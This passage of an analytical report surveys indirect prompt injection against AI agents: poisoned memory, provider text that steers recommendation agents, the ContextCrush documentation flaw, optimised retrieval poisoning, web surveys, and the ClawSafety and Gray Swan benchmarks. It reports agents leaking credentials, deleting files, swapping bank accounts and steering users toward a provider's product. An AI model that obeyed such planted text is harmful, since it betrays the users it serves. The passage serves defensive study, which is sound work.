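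Inspection is difficult here for the same reason as with EchoLeak, since a sentence about a supplier's preferred bank account is an ordinary thing to remember. Microsoft therefore adds the principle that a service should establish the user's intent and the text's origin before storing the text. It describes full tracing, from source content to stored memory to later effects, as a goal. Rehberger has a simpler proposal, that an assistant should suggest a memory rather than save it unless the user's own message clearly asked for one. A user who was shown the rule about passwords would probably have declined it.

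*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, May 2026) works out the record-keeping approach in detail for agents such as OpenClaw, which run continuously on the owner's computer and combine messaging, memory, skills, scheduled jobs and system commands under the owner's identity. Maloyan and Namiot define a sleeper channel as a route by which untrusted text enters such an agent, stays in one of its stores and takes effect later without further action by the attacker.

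In one example, an email recommends a daily health check for the computer and includes a web address. The agent saves a summary that includes the address. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email, and it creates a scheduled job that reports to that address, which the attacker controls. The system treats the job as the owner's because the owner asked for it.

OpenClaw already wraps outside text in markers and adds a security warning. Maloyan and Namiot gave a model that warning, the saved note wrapped in the markers, and the owner's request. The model created the job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 runs, and in 7 of 10 runs of a two-stage version.

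The samples behind these figures are small and come from a single model. The owner had also asked for what the email described, so a model that set it up was doing what it was told, and a human assistant might have done the same. The probe is good evidence that a warning in the context does not prevent this kind of mistake, but it provides little evidence about how often models obey a stored instruction that the user never asked about.

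### How the provenance gate works

The proposed defence keeps a set of sources for every item the agent handles. Write Π(b) for the set of sources that contributed to an item b. If the agent makes a new item from b₁ to bₙ, the new item inherits all their sources:

Π(new item) = Π(b₁) ∪ Π(b₂) ∪ … ∪ Π(bₙ).

A summary of a stranger's email therefore still has the stranger as one of its sources, however much the model rewords the email. CaMeL and FIDES, two other agent designs, also use labels that stay with data.

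Let T be the set of sources the owner trusts. Before the agent does anything with lasting or outside effects, software outside the model works out the sources of that action, a, and allows it only if

Π(a) ⊆ T, or the owner has approved exactly this action.

The approval covers one action with all its details, expires, and works only once. It arrives over a separate channel that the model can't write to. If the software can't establish where something came from, it refuses the action.

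The gate allows writes to memory, so the agent can save the note about the health check, which the gate labels with the email's sender. This is sensible, because an agent that could not remember anything from outside would not be much use. The gate blocks the agent later, when it tries to create the scheduled job. Creating or changing a skill, writing a file outside a scratch area, running a system command and sending a message must also pass the gate. However, the poisoned note stays in memory and can still influence the agent's reasoning.

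The drawback arises because the software can't detect which passages the model relied on for an action, so it counts everything that has been in the context since the session began as a source. If the agent reads one email from a stranger in the morning, every later message, file or scheduled job in that session needs the owner's approval. Every such action also needs approval in a session that recalls the labelled note.

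An importer might want a person to approve each payment anyway, but would be less willing to have someone approve every routine reply to a supplier. A person who approves dozens of actions a day is also likely to stop reading them. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that an owner may approve a malicious action that looks harmless. In the health check example, the owner would see the full web address but might not know whose it was.

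The gate also depends on correct labels. The threat model covers strangers whose text reaches the agent through services the owner has enabled, but not an attacker who takes over the owner's account, as in the Cowork case. An owner who read the altered security skill on screen and vouched for it would also have vouched for its invisible text. The paper adds a signed list of the kinds of action each skill may attempt, which would at least limit what hidden text could do.

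Maloyan and Namiot prove that, if seven conditions hold, the gate allows an action only when its sources are entirely trusted or it has a valid approval. The most demanding condition requires every read and write to pass through one of ten checkpoints. They have built five of these, around job scheduling. A skill that acts without passing a checkpoint bypasses the gate unless a sandbox contains it.

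Their code passes 42 tests, which check that it follows the design. In a simulated run, it blocked the attacker's scheduled job, which went ahead when there was no defence and when the model was only given a warning. They have not yet measured how often the gate would stop real attacks or how much legitimate work it would hold up. They plan to do so in a later study with at least 200 runs per condition and a set of 50 harmless tasks.

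## Subscribed feeds, reference services and search results

The small importer's assistant takes exchange rates from a currency feed, which the firm subscribes to so that nobody has to look them up. Companies rely on product catalogues, software documentation and search in the same way. An attacker can get instructions into these services without emailing anyone or stealing an account. The attacker may be the provider itself, a stranger who writes on the provider's platform, or someone who publishes a page and waits for it to appear in search results. The remedies differ, because a firm can drop a provider but has no way to exclude everyone who publishes on the web.

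### When the provider writes the instruction

In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when a provider tries to get its product chosen by instructing the customer's assistant. A provider is any outside party whose offer is among the options the assistant compares. It controls only the content attached to its own offer. It can't change the user's request, the assistant's tools or the published facts about any product, and it doesn't know who the user is.

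The assistant is a proactive agent, meaning that it decides when and how to help without a separate request each time. It might notice that the user is choosing a product, suggest one, explain why it suits them and offer to prepare the next step. Wang and colleagues write such a proposal as

P = (c, r, s),

where c is the option the agent recommends, r is the reason it gives this particular user, and s is the further help it offers, such as a set-up checklist. The provider's text tries to turn all three towards its own product. The same text works for every customer because the agent supplies the personal part, by looking up what the user needs and matching it to true facts about the product. The provider never sees the user's data but still benefits from it.

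The group tested this on 144 invented decisions, each between three products. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models simulated the user: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The group ran each decision once with neutral provider text and once with the injected instructions, changing nothing else. The provider's product always met the user's core requirements, but in a third of the decisions it was plainly worse than the alternatives. The table gives averages over the six simulated users in three existing test environments.

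| Environment | How the agent learns about the user | Agent recommended the product: neutral, injected | User accepted it: neutral, injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | Reads the user's notes | 42.9%, 99.8% | 9.5%, 86.9% |
| TGL | Follows the user's activity and decides whether to step in | 47.5%, 95.6% | 15.9%, 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | Retrieves memories of earlier interactions | 36.0%, 73.5% | 27.0%, 60.6% |

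In one PARE run, the user needed software to manage requests to an online service. With the neutral text, GPT-5 recommended a competitor and marked the provider's product "Not recommended". With the injected text, it recommended the provider's product, which would take 154 hours of engineering work, compared with 134 and 140 for the two alternatives. It explained how the product fitted the user's existing set-up, and the user accepted the recommendation.

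The PARE result probably overstates how much of the effect was bias. GPT-5 almost never connected the product to the user's notes when the text was neutral, and nearly always did when the text was injected. The injection therefore made the proposals both more personal and more slanted, and simulated users who had been rejecting most proposals began to accept them. When GPT-5 played the user, the share of runs in which the user chose any product rose from 36% to 90%. In ProPerSim, the agent already personalised its recommendations of the product without the injection, so the gain of 34 percentage points there, which is still large, is a cleaner measure of steering.

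The provider's instruction to relate the product to the user's circumstances affected acceptance more than its other instructions did. With GPT-5 as the user in PARE, an instruction only to favour the product raised acceptance from 12% to 44%, and adding the instruction about the user's circumstances raised it to 80%. Instructions to favour the product and offer extra help, without personal reasons, led to a recommendation in 98% of runs but acceptance in only 34%, a difference that counting recommendations alone would have missed.

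Wang and colleagues also ran 25 longer conversations in which the provider wanted something the user had good reason to refuse, such as unpaid work or permission to publish a private thank-you message as a testimonial. With GPT-5 on both sides, the assistant supported the provider's goal at some point in 92% of the conversations, compared with 32% without the injection. The user fully agreed in six conversations with the injection and two without it. In the testimonial case, with Gemini 3 Pro as the assistant, the user refused and the assistant asked them to reconsider. It used the user's worry about an official endorsement to suggest a purely personal one. The user refused again, and the assistant accepted the refusal.

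All of these users were language models, and real customers might be more suspicious or less attentive. The group was also measuring what happens after an injection works, so it didn't test the attack against defences or try to maximise its success.

### Where a recommendation ends

Providers have always written sales copy, and an assistant that ignored everything a seller wrote could not compare products. Wang and colleagues argue that permission to publish content about a product does not include permission to direct the user's agent. On this view, a provider may say that its software suits small teams, but may not tell the agent which product to keep presenting or how to answer the user's doubts.

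Whether a text is phrased as an instruction doesn't reliably show which side of that line it falls on. Google searched the public web for injected instructions and found site owners who had written instructions for AI summaries to add relevant context for their readers. It classed these as benign but noted that the same technique would be malicious if it added misinformation or tried to send readers to other sites. Documentation may also instruct assistants to avoid an outdated function, and most users would want their assistant to follow that instruction. But flattery can bias an agent without instructing it to do anything, as in Qu and colleagues' example of the paper reviewer.

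Their requirement that irrelevant additions should not change an agent's decision is more useful here. Wang and colleagues' experiment comes close to applying it, since the facts about the products stayed fixed and the advice changed. An operator could run a similar check by reducing each product entry to its verifiable facts, asking the agent again and comparing the answers. This would be slow and would not help much when the facts are in dispute.

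The user relied on the agent to compare the options on their behalf, and the agent organised the comparison around one seller's interests. A provider could reply that the user receives accurate information and a product that does the job, and makes the final decision, which was mostly true in these tests. But a client whose insurance broker secretly takes instructions from one insurer has a legitimate complaint, even though they can refuse the policy.

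The importer can avoid most of this with its currency feed. The feed's owner might also sell currency contracts and add a note telling assistants to recommend them. But the firm needs only the rate, so ordinary software can extract the number and discard the note before the model receives anything. This doesn't work for a product catalogue, because the assistant has to read the descriptions.

### When a stranger writes on the provider's platform

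Coding assistants often need documentation newer than their training data. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes Context7, a service run by the company Upstash that gives assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code documentation for software libraries, the reusable packages of code that programmers build on. Context7 delivers it through an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data to an agent in a standard format. The server had about 50,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub and more than 8 million downloads.

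Context7 also let the maintainers of a library add instructions for AI assistants. Researchers at the security company Noma found that an attacker could use this feature to instruct other people's coding agents, and named the flaw ContextCrush. When a developer's agent made a routine request for documentation, the planted instructions could make it send credentials from the developer's files to the attacker and delete files on the developer's machine, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD, *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, 2026). The flaw affects versions up to 2.1.2.

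VulnCheck's *Context7 prompt injection via custom AI instructions*, which credits Noma's Eli Ainhorn with discovering the flaw, rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10, while Infosecurity Magazine calls it critical. The score's components explain some of the gap. The flaw is scored as causing no damage to Context7 itself but high potential damage to the systems connected to it, through a simple attack that requires only low-level privileges. A developer who saw only the "medium" rating could easily underestimate the risk to their own machine.

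Like a skill, this feature existed to deliver instructions for an agent to follow. A user installs a particular skill, but a developer who connects Context7 gets instructions from whoever maintains each library's entry, and probably never looks up who that is. The stars and downloads are evidence that developers find the server useful, but they provide no information about those maintainers. Public issues on code-hosting sites raise a similar problem because outsiders can write them.

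Screening the instructions is as hard as screening business email, because legitimate documentation often discusses credentials and the files that hold them. Restricting what an agent can do in response to a documentation request looks more reliable. Looking up how a function works should not lead an agent to delete files or send credentials to an unfamiliar server, however the documentation is worded. Neither NVD nor VulnCheck reports that a developer lost anything through the flaw.

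There is little public evidence of prompt injection through news feeds. Many sites publish their newest items as an RSS feed, a standard format that subscribers' software fetches automatically. An assistant that summarises a feed reads whatever the publisher put in it, so an injected item should work much as an injected email does. But neither the ContextCrush disclosures nor the two large web surveys, by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues, document an attack through a news or RSS feed. The newsletters in the Copilot Cowork demonstration were harmless.

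### When a search has to find the text

A subscriber's software fetches every item in a feed, but a search returns only a few documents out of thousands or millions, so an attacker who plants text in a searchable collection also has to get the search to return it.

Many assistants search by meaning. An embedding model, E, converts each document into a list of numbers in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the query in the same way, and the system scores each document d against the query q by the angle between the two lists:

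sim(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖).

The score lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means a closer match. The system puts the K best-scoring documents into the model's context, so a planted text gets in only if fewer than K legitimate documents score higher. An attack then has two hurdles:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed, given that it was retrieved).

Much of the earlier research placed the planted text in the model's context from the start, so it measured whether the model followed the text but not whether a search would retrieve it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured both. They used 11 standard collections, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, on subjects such as finance, medicine and general knowledge. They tested 100 queries per collection, adding a single malicious text for each query and checking whether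 it appeared in the top five results.

When the researchers planted only an instruction, the search never returned it in any collection. They then optimised the text for the query, using only the embedding model's public interface and without seeing the other documents. The search now returned it almost every time in most collections, and typically in more than 80% of cases in the two hardest. The optimisation cost as little as $0.21 per query.

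The attack's success depended on how well the legitimate documents matched the query, while the size of the collection made no noticeable difference. In the largest collection, the fifth-best legitimate document had an average score of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 when it failed. A company with many good documents on a subject is therefore somewhat harder to attack through questions on that subject than a company with one vague memo.

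The attacker also has to guess what someone will ask, but the guess needn't be exact. Rewording the query reduced retrieval of the attacker's text by less than ten percentage points in most collections, and optimising the text for several wordings at once eliminated that drop. Guessing the embedding model matters more. Text optimised for a small Qwen model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's model, but text optimised for OpenAI's model did so 74% of the time on average across the models tested.

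The finding that unoptimised text never surfaces needs careful interpretation, because the planted text was a general-purpose instruction unrelated to the question. An attacker who writes a plausible email about the subject, as in EchoLeak, has a much better chance of getting it retrieved, even without optimisation. Some assistants also present almost no retrieval hurdle. Chang, Bao and colleagues criticise experiments in which the user asks about the latest email, because this guarantees that the malicious text is in the context, but many people do use mail assistants this way.

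The group then tested the whole chain with real emails from the energy company Enron. The agents could search the mail, send messages, list contacts and run programs, and the user asked ten ordinary questions about topics that many of the emails discussed. A single malicious email per question appeared in the search results nearly every time, even though the agents often reworded the question before searching.

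The result depended on the action and on how the system divided the work. A single agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in more than 90% of runs. It ran the attacker's program, which stole the keys used for logging in to other computers, in only 2% to 4%. When several GPT-4o agents shared the work, the theft succeeded in up to 80% of runs. Chang, Bao and colleagues suggest that the agent that ran the program saw neither the email nor the user's question, and so treated the code as if it came from another agent in the system. Passing the text between agents removed the record of where it came from, much as saving a document's text to memory does.

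These results apply only to search that uses embeddings alone. The researchers did not test hybrid systems, which also match keywords, or systems that re-rank results with a second model, and they acknowledge that either might reduce the attack's success. Public search engines use many other signals, so the same attack may not get a page to the top of a web search.

One poisoned document in a chatbot's knowledge base can affect every user whose question retrieves it, as Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. Outsiders can often add documents to the knowledge base legitimately, by posting a product review or opening a support ticket.

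### How much of this is on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made one of the first large counts of injected instructions on public websites. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so they grouped the matches, reviewed them by hand and rejected more than half.

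That left 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The researchers used these extra cases to study what the instructions were for, not to estimate how common they are.

In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 81% of the instructions, contributors of material such as job advertisements wrote 18%, and commenters wrote 2%. But an operator can put the same text on thousands of pages at once, which inflates the operators' share. Instructions in comments are much more prominent when counted by host, appearing on 81 of the 285 hosts.

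Most apparent aims across all three data sources were not theft. One instruction can have several aims, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts | What the text typically asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Random numbers or nonsense instead of the task |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | 1,795 | No reuse of personal or copyrighted material |
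| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 | A telltale response that reveals an AI system |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | An unrelated task, for no evident purpose |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | A good review, a citation or a recommendation |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | The system's hidden instructions or other secrets |

Much of this comes from a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their content. Owners who can't reliably keep AI crawlers out try to spoil the content the crawlers collect. But the disruption category also includes 157 instructions to run commands, some of them destructive. If an agent with the right access obeyed them, they could do more damage than the few attempts at theft.

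Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injected texts. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection then. Around 87% of the instructions were invisible to human visitors.

To test the instructions, the researchers took 100 of them, gave the pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text, a common preparation step, can remove the markup that hides a passage but keep the passage, so the model receives text that a reader of the page can't see. Commercial closed models complied in 0.6% of runs. The rates were lowest for pages in raw form, partly because many of those pages were too long for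 the model to process.

Google reported in April 2026 that malicious injections on the web had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It searched successive editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for known phrases. It then had its Gemini model classify the matches and checked the results by hand. Its malicious category covers attempts to steal data or destroy files, and excludes pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. Google did not publish the counts behind the percentage, but it described the data theft attempts as few and unsophisticated, so the increase could amount to a small number of pages. It still expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents can now do more and attackers can automate their work.

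Neither survey can show how many attacks succeeded. An attack succeeds only if someone's agent opens the page, its software passes the text to the model, the model obeys, and the agent has the access the attacker wants, and a page count measures none of these steps. About half of the instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' collection were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page and that many assistants probably never pass to the model.

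The counts could also miss the more capable attackers. Both surveys searched for known phrases, so they would probably miss unusually worded instructions, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their survey could also miss instructions in other languages. Their finding that 99% of the instructions are meant to replace the model's task partly reflects the phrases they searched for. Provider text that subtly instructs an assistant to favour one product might not match any of those phrases. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and serve the archive's crawler a clean page. Common Crawl lacks most social media, as well as mailboxes, shared folders and installed skills. The ClawSafety benchmark does compare web pages with mail and skills under test conditions.

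## ClawSafety: do agents resist less when the source is trusted?

In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's resistance to injection depends on where the text comes from. They built 120 test cases, each with the attacker's content in one of three channels: a skill file, an email from a trusted sender or a web page. The attacks worked most often through skill files and least often through web pages. Wei and colleagues call this a "trust-level gradient", in which agents resist less the more they trust the source. The results fit that reading, but the attacks also differed between channels, which makes the effect of trust hard to isolate.

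### How the test worked

The cases cover software engineering, finance, healthcare administration, law, and DevOps (keeping a company's software and servers running). Each field has eight cases per channel and a workspace of 50 to 60 files, with emails, chat logs, meeting notes and a handful of colleagues. The attacker's text is therefore one item among many ordinary ones.

Each case was a 64-turn conversation. For the first 45 turns, the user had the agent search the web, read files and review code. The agent encountered the attacker's text between turns 46 and 48. In the remaining turns, the user asked for reports, email drafts and checklists, each of which gave the agent a chance to do what the attacker wanted.

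The attacks tried to make the agent disclose secrets, alter configuration files, swap a destination such as a bank account, forward credentials or delete files. Each channel had roughly the same mix of these aims. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action. The researchers ran each case three times and took the majority outcome.

All five models ran on the OpenClaw framework, the software that gives the model its tools and assembles its context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ran on Nanobot, a lightweight alternative, and on NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with tighter limits on files and network access. That makes seven combinations of model and framework, for a total of 7 × 120 × 3 = 2,520 runs. The table gives the attack success rate for each combination, in percent.

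| Model | Framework | All cases | Web | Email | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 40.0 | 20.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenClaw | 55.0 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenClaw | 60.8 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | OpenClaw | 67.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenClaw | 75.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | NemoClaw | 45.8 | 20.8 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
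| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nanobot | 48.6 | 33.3 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| Average, OpenClaw only | | 59.7 | 43.0 | 60.5 | 75.5 |
| Average, all seven rows | | 56.1 | 38.4 | 60.5 | 69.4 |

Wei and colleagues quote the averages in the last row, which count Sonnet 4.6 three times. The OpenClaw averages are better for comparing the five models across channels.

On OpenClaw, attacks on every model succeeded most often through skills, then email, then web pages. Wei and colleagues report that this gradient was steepest for Sonnet 4.6 and flattest for GPT-5.1. They attribute Sonnet 4.6's steeper gradient to safety training that makes it more careful with less trusted sources. But the gap between skills and web pages was 35 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and 30 for GPT-5.1, a difference of two cases out of 40. Sonnet 4.6 resisted more attacks than GPT-5.1 in every channel, with little sign that it adjusted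 better to the source.

Attacks succeeded most often when they aimed to disclose secrets, with rates from 65% for Sonnet 4.6 to 93% for GPT-5.1. An attack counted as a success if the agent included planted secrets in a document such as a report or an email draft, which might have gone to a colleague, so these rates overstate how often an attacker would have received the data. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or deleted production files, whereas GPT-5.1 did so in 60% to 63% of cases. Each of those two aims had only 15 cases, so Sonnet's true rate on similar attacks could be as high as about 18%.

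### The reversal on Nanobot

With Sonnet 4.6 on Nanobot, injections through email succeeded more often than those through skills, and on NemoClaw the two tied. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the combination of model and framework. This is plausible, since the framework determines how a skill or an email reaches the model, and one that presents skills less prominently could weaken their influence.

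The evidence for the reversal is limited, however. With 40 cases per channel, every rate should be a multiple of 2.5%, but 33.3%, 58.3% and 20.8% are not. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, though all six Nanobot and NemoClaw rates would fit 24 cases per channel. The reversal would then be 15 successes through email against 12 through skills. If the researchers used only some of the five settings on these frameworks, the settings could account for part of the difference, because attacks in DevOps succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks in law.

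*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, provides better evidence that the framework matters. The researchers took 456 attacks that had succeeded in a simple framework and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, keeping the model, task and attack the same. Only 102 (22%) worked again. Some of that drop is probably chance, since an attack chosen because it worked once will sometimes fail on a second try even if nothing changes.

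Web pages had the lowest rate in all seven rows of the ClawSafety table. The order of skills and email is much less certain.

### Trust or better attacks?

The researchers wrote separate attacks for each channel and kept refining them until they worked. Write S(a, c) for the success rate when a set of attack texts a arrives through channel c, with k for the texts written for skills and w for those written for web pages. The gap that ClawSafety measured then has two parts:

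S(k, skill) − S(w, web) = [S(k, skill) − S(k, web)] + [S(k, web) − S(w, web)].

The first bracket is the effect of the channel, because it compares the same texts in two places. The second is the effect of the texts, because it compares two sets of texts in the same place. Both brackets contain S(k, web), the success rate of the skill texts on web pages, which nobody measured, so the two effects can't be separated. The agreement between the five models doesn't separate them either. All five faced the same texts, so if the skill attacks were better written, every model would show the same order.

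How the attacks were developed gives some support to the trust explanation. Wei and colleagues report that the web attacks took 23 versions. The first 15 failed against every model, mostly because agents compared the page with the user's own files and believed the files. The researchers worked longer on the web attacks than on the email attacks and still got a lower success rate, which suggests that web pages are harder to attack through.

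The email attacks went through five generations. Agents caught a lone message with false payment details because every other file contradicted it. The design that worked put the false details in five places, including meeting notes and an audit record, and presented the email as a reminder of a change that seemed to have been planned for weeks. An outsider who can only send email couldn't do that. The design also seems to conflict with the rule that the attacker controls exactly one channel, so the email rate may partly reflect attacks in which the attacker has already edited the company's files.

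Skills also differ from the other two channels in that agents are supposed to follow them, so a high rate for skills does not necessarily mean that the agent misjudged how much to trust a source.

A controlled comparison would change only the source and keep the text, the requested action, the user's task, the surrounding files, the point in the conversation, the model and the framework the same. But a text written as a colleague's email looks odd on a web page, so the fairest design would deliver each of the 120 texts through all three channels and compare each text's results across channels. That is 360 conditions, or 1,080 runs per model with three repeats, fewer than half the runs in the original experiment.

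For a firm like the small importer, a test within email alone would be more useful. It would send the same message from a colleague, a known supplier and a stranger. ClawSafety's email cases only used senders the user was supposed to trust. During development, the researchers saw agents reject requests from unknown addresses regardless of wording, but the paper gives no figures for this.

### Familiar names and familiar files

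The closest thing to a controlled test of trust in Wei and colleagues' paper is a small experiment on names. They ran Sonnet 4.6 on eight DevOps cases, each with five planted secrets. In the normal setup, where the workspace identifies colleagues by name and the names match the senders of the malicious emails, the agent disclosed all 40 secrets. It disclosed 19 after the researchers replaced the names with job titles and left the attacker's content unchanged.

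ClawSafety concludes that the agent trusts a sender it can match to a colleague it already knows about. This is the paper's best evidence that familiarity itself lowers resistance, because the attack stayed the same. But it covers only eight cases on one model in one setting. Removing every name also changes more than the sender's familiarity. An agent that doesn't know who its colleagues are may write reports with fewer details of any kind.

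There was a similar pattern with files. Sonnet 4.6 ran a harmful script without inspecting it when the script had replaced a file that other documents already mentioned, but it read and refused to run a similar script that arrived as a new file. This is only one pair of cases, though it matches how people treat software they have used before. If the pattern holds, an altered skill would be more dangerous than an unfamiliar one.

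A third comparison is less convincing. The agent disclosed secrets in response to an email from the treasurer but not one from the chief financial officer. Wei and colleagues infer that a plausible role matters more than rank. But the treasurer's email made a specific request while the other made a broad one, so the wording could explain the result without any difference in trust.

### Commands and statements of fact

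Wei and colleagues also compared three malicious web pages in the DevOps setting. The pages looked alike, reached Sonnet 4.6 in the same way and concerned the same kind of data. Two contained an instruction to update a record, while the third contained only a statement that one of the company's identifiers did not match the live system.

The agent checked the first command against four other sources, found nothing to support it and left the record unchanged. It rejected the second as a prompt injection attack, but its warning repeated the attacker's value, which the researchers scored as a partial success for the attack. The agent accepted the statement as a genuine finding without any checks and put the false value in a report for a vice president.

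The paper concludes that statements of fact bypass "all defenses", but one statement tested on one model is far too little evidence for that. The cases also differed in more than grammar, since the commands asked the agent to change a record, while the statement only had to appear in a report. Reporting a discrepancy is part of an agent's job when something has gone wrong. A fair test would phrase the same false claim as a command and as a statement, seek the same outcome from both, and repeat this over dozens of cases.

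Still, the finding agrees with Forcepoint's test of a forged email thread that contained no instructions. In one of ClawSafety's finance cases, a page with a false regulatory alert about a bank account led Gemini 2.5 Pro to use the attacker's account number instead of the correct one, but Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack.

An email to the importer from the Danish timber supplier's address might only state that the supplier has changed banks. A model trained to ignore commands in email could follow that training and still use the new account number. Spotting the fraud requires checking the claim against something the sender can't edit, for example by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

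### What 464 attackers achieved

ClawSafety's attack success rates are far higher than those in the largest public test of indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%.

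In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as email or shopping services. In 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Participants wrote the text for one fixed place, such as a product review, an email, a code comment or an advertisement. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final answer to the user.

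Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% against Kimi K2. The rates were much lower for the three Claude models: 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Even so, participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The competition's rates include every failed draft by every participant, while ClawSafety tested only designs that its researchers had already refined. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But the rates are a poor measure of how often a skilled attacker's finished work succeeds. When the organisers replayed 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 on the other models, between 44% and 81% worked, which is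 close to ClawSafety's range.

Both studies tested two of the same models but ranked them in opposite order. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the competition but the second most resistant of five in ClawSafety. The GPT models were among the more resistant in the competition, but GPT-5.1 was the most vulnerable in ClawSafety. A firm that relied on either ranking alone could easily choose a poor model for its own mix of sources and tasks.

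Dziemian and colleagues report their results by setting: 4.8% for tool use, 3.1% for operating a screen and 2.5% for coding. They do not compare trusted sources with untrusted ones.

### Results for newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with ones that resist injection better. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 improves on Sonnet 4.6, especially in resisting prompt injection. Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model in ClawSafety. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Developers now cover the subject routinely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card, the safety document released with those two models in November, has a section on prompt injection in agents.

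OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red for these tests, so the result may partly reflect practice against similar attacks.

Gray Swan's external test is more informative. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its early 2026 competitions to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. It was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. People wrote those attacks before Astra's release, so attackers who can practise on Astra may do better.

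GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance rate also depended heavily on the test. It resisted more than 96% of the attacks in OpenAI's main evaluation. In another evaluation, which OpenAI repeatedly revised to provoke failures, it found a simulated message board with instructions to act improperly and followed them in 52% of samples, compared with 0% for Astra.

The number of attempts also matters. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have reached about 86% after only ten attempts (1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰). Attacks must therefore have succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost always failed in others. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts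 failed.

None of these results separates trusted sources from untrusted ones. The Opus 4.6 figures are broken down by type of interface, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed into the chat better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, but it groups all outside content together. Nguyen and colleagues come closest. They record whether each injection arrived in a file, a configuration setting, terminal output or another technical route, across 19 models with an average success rate of 19.6%. But a file can come from a colleague or a stranger, and they do not record which.

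Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate in Nguyen and colleagues' table, at 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and they warn against reading the figure as a sign of resistance.

The external test of Astra concerned instructions in untrusted content, so its low rate does not show how the model would treat a malicious skill, which the model receives as guidance to follow. OpenAI has retired an older injection test called "Connectors", its name for links to services such as email and file storage, because recent models score too high for it to distinguish between them. A new version could send the same attacks from a colleague's address and a stranger's, and report the two rates separately.

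## How sources are labelled, and how a label can be wrong

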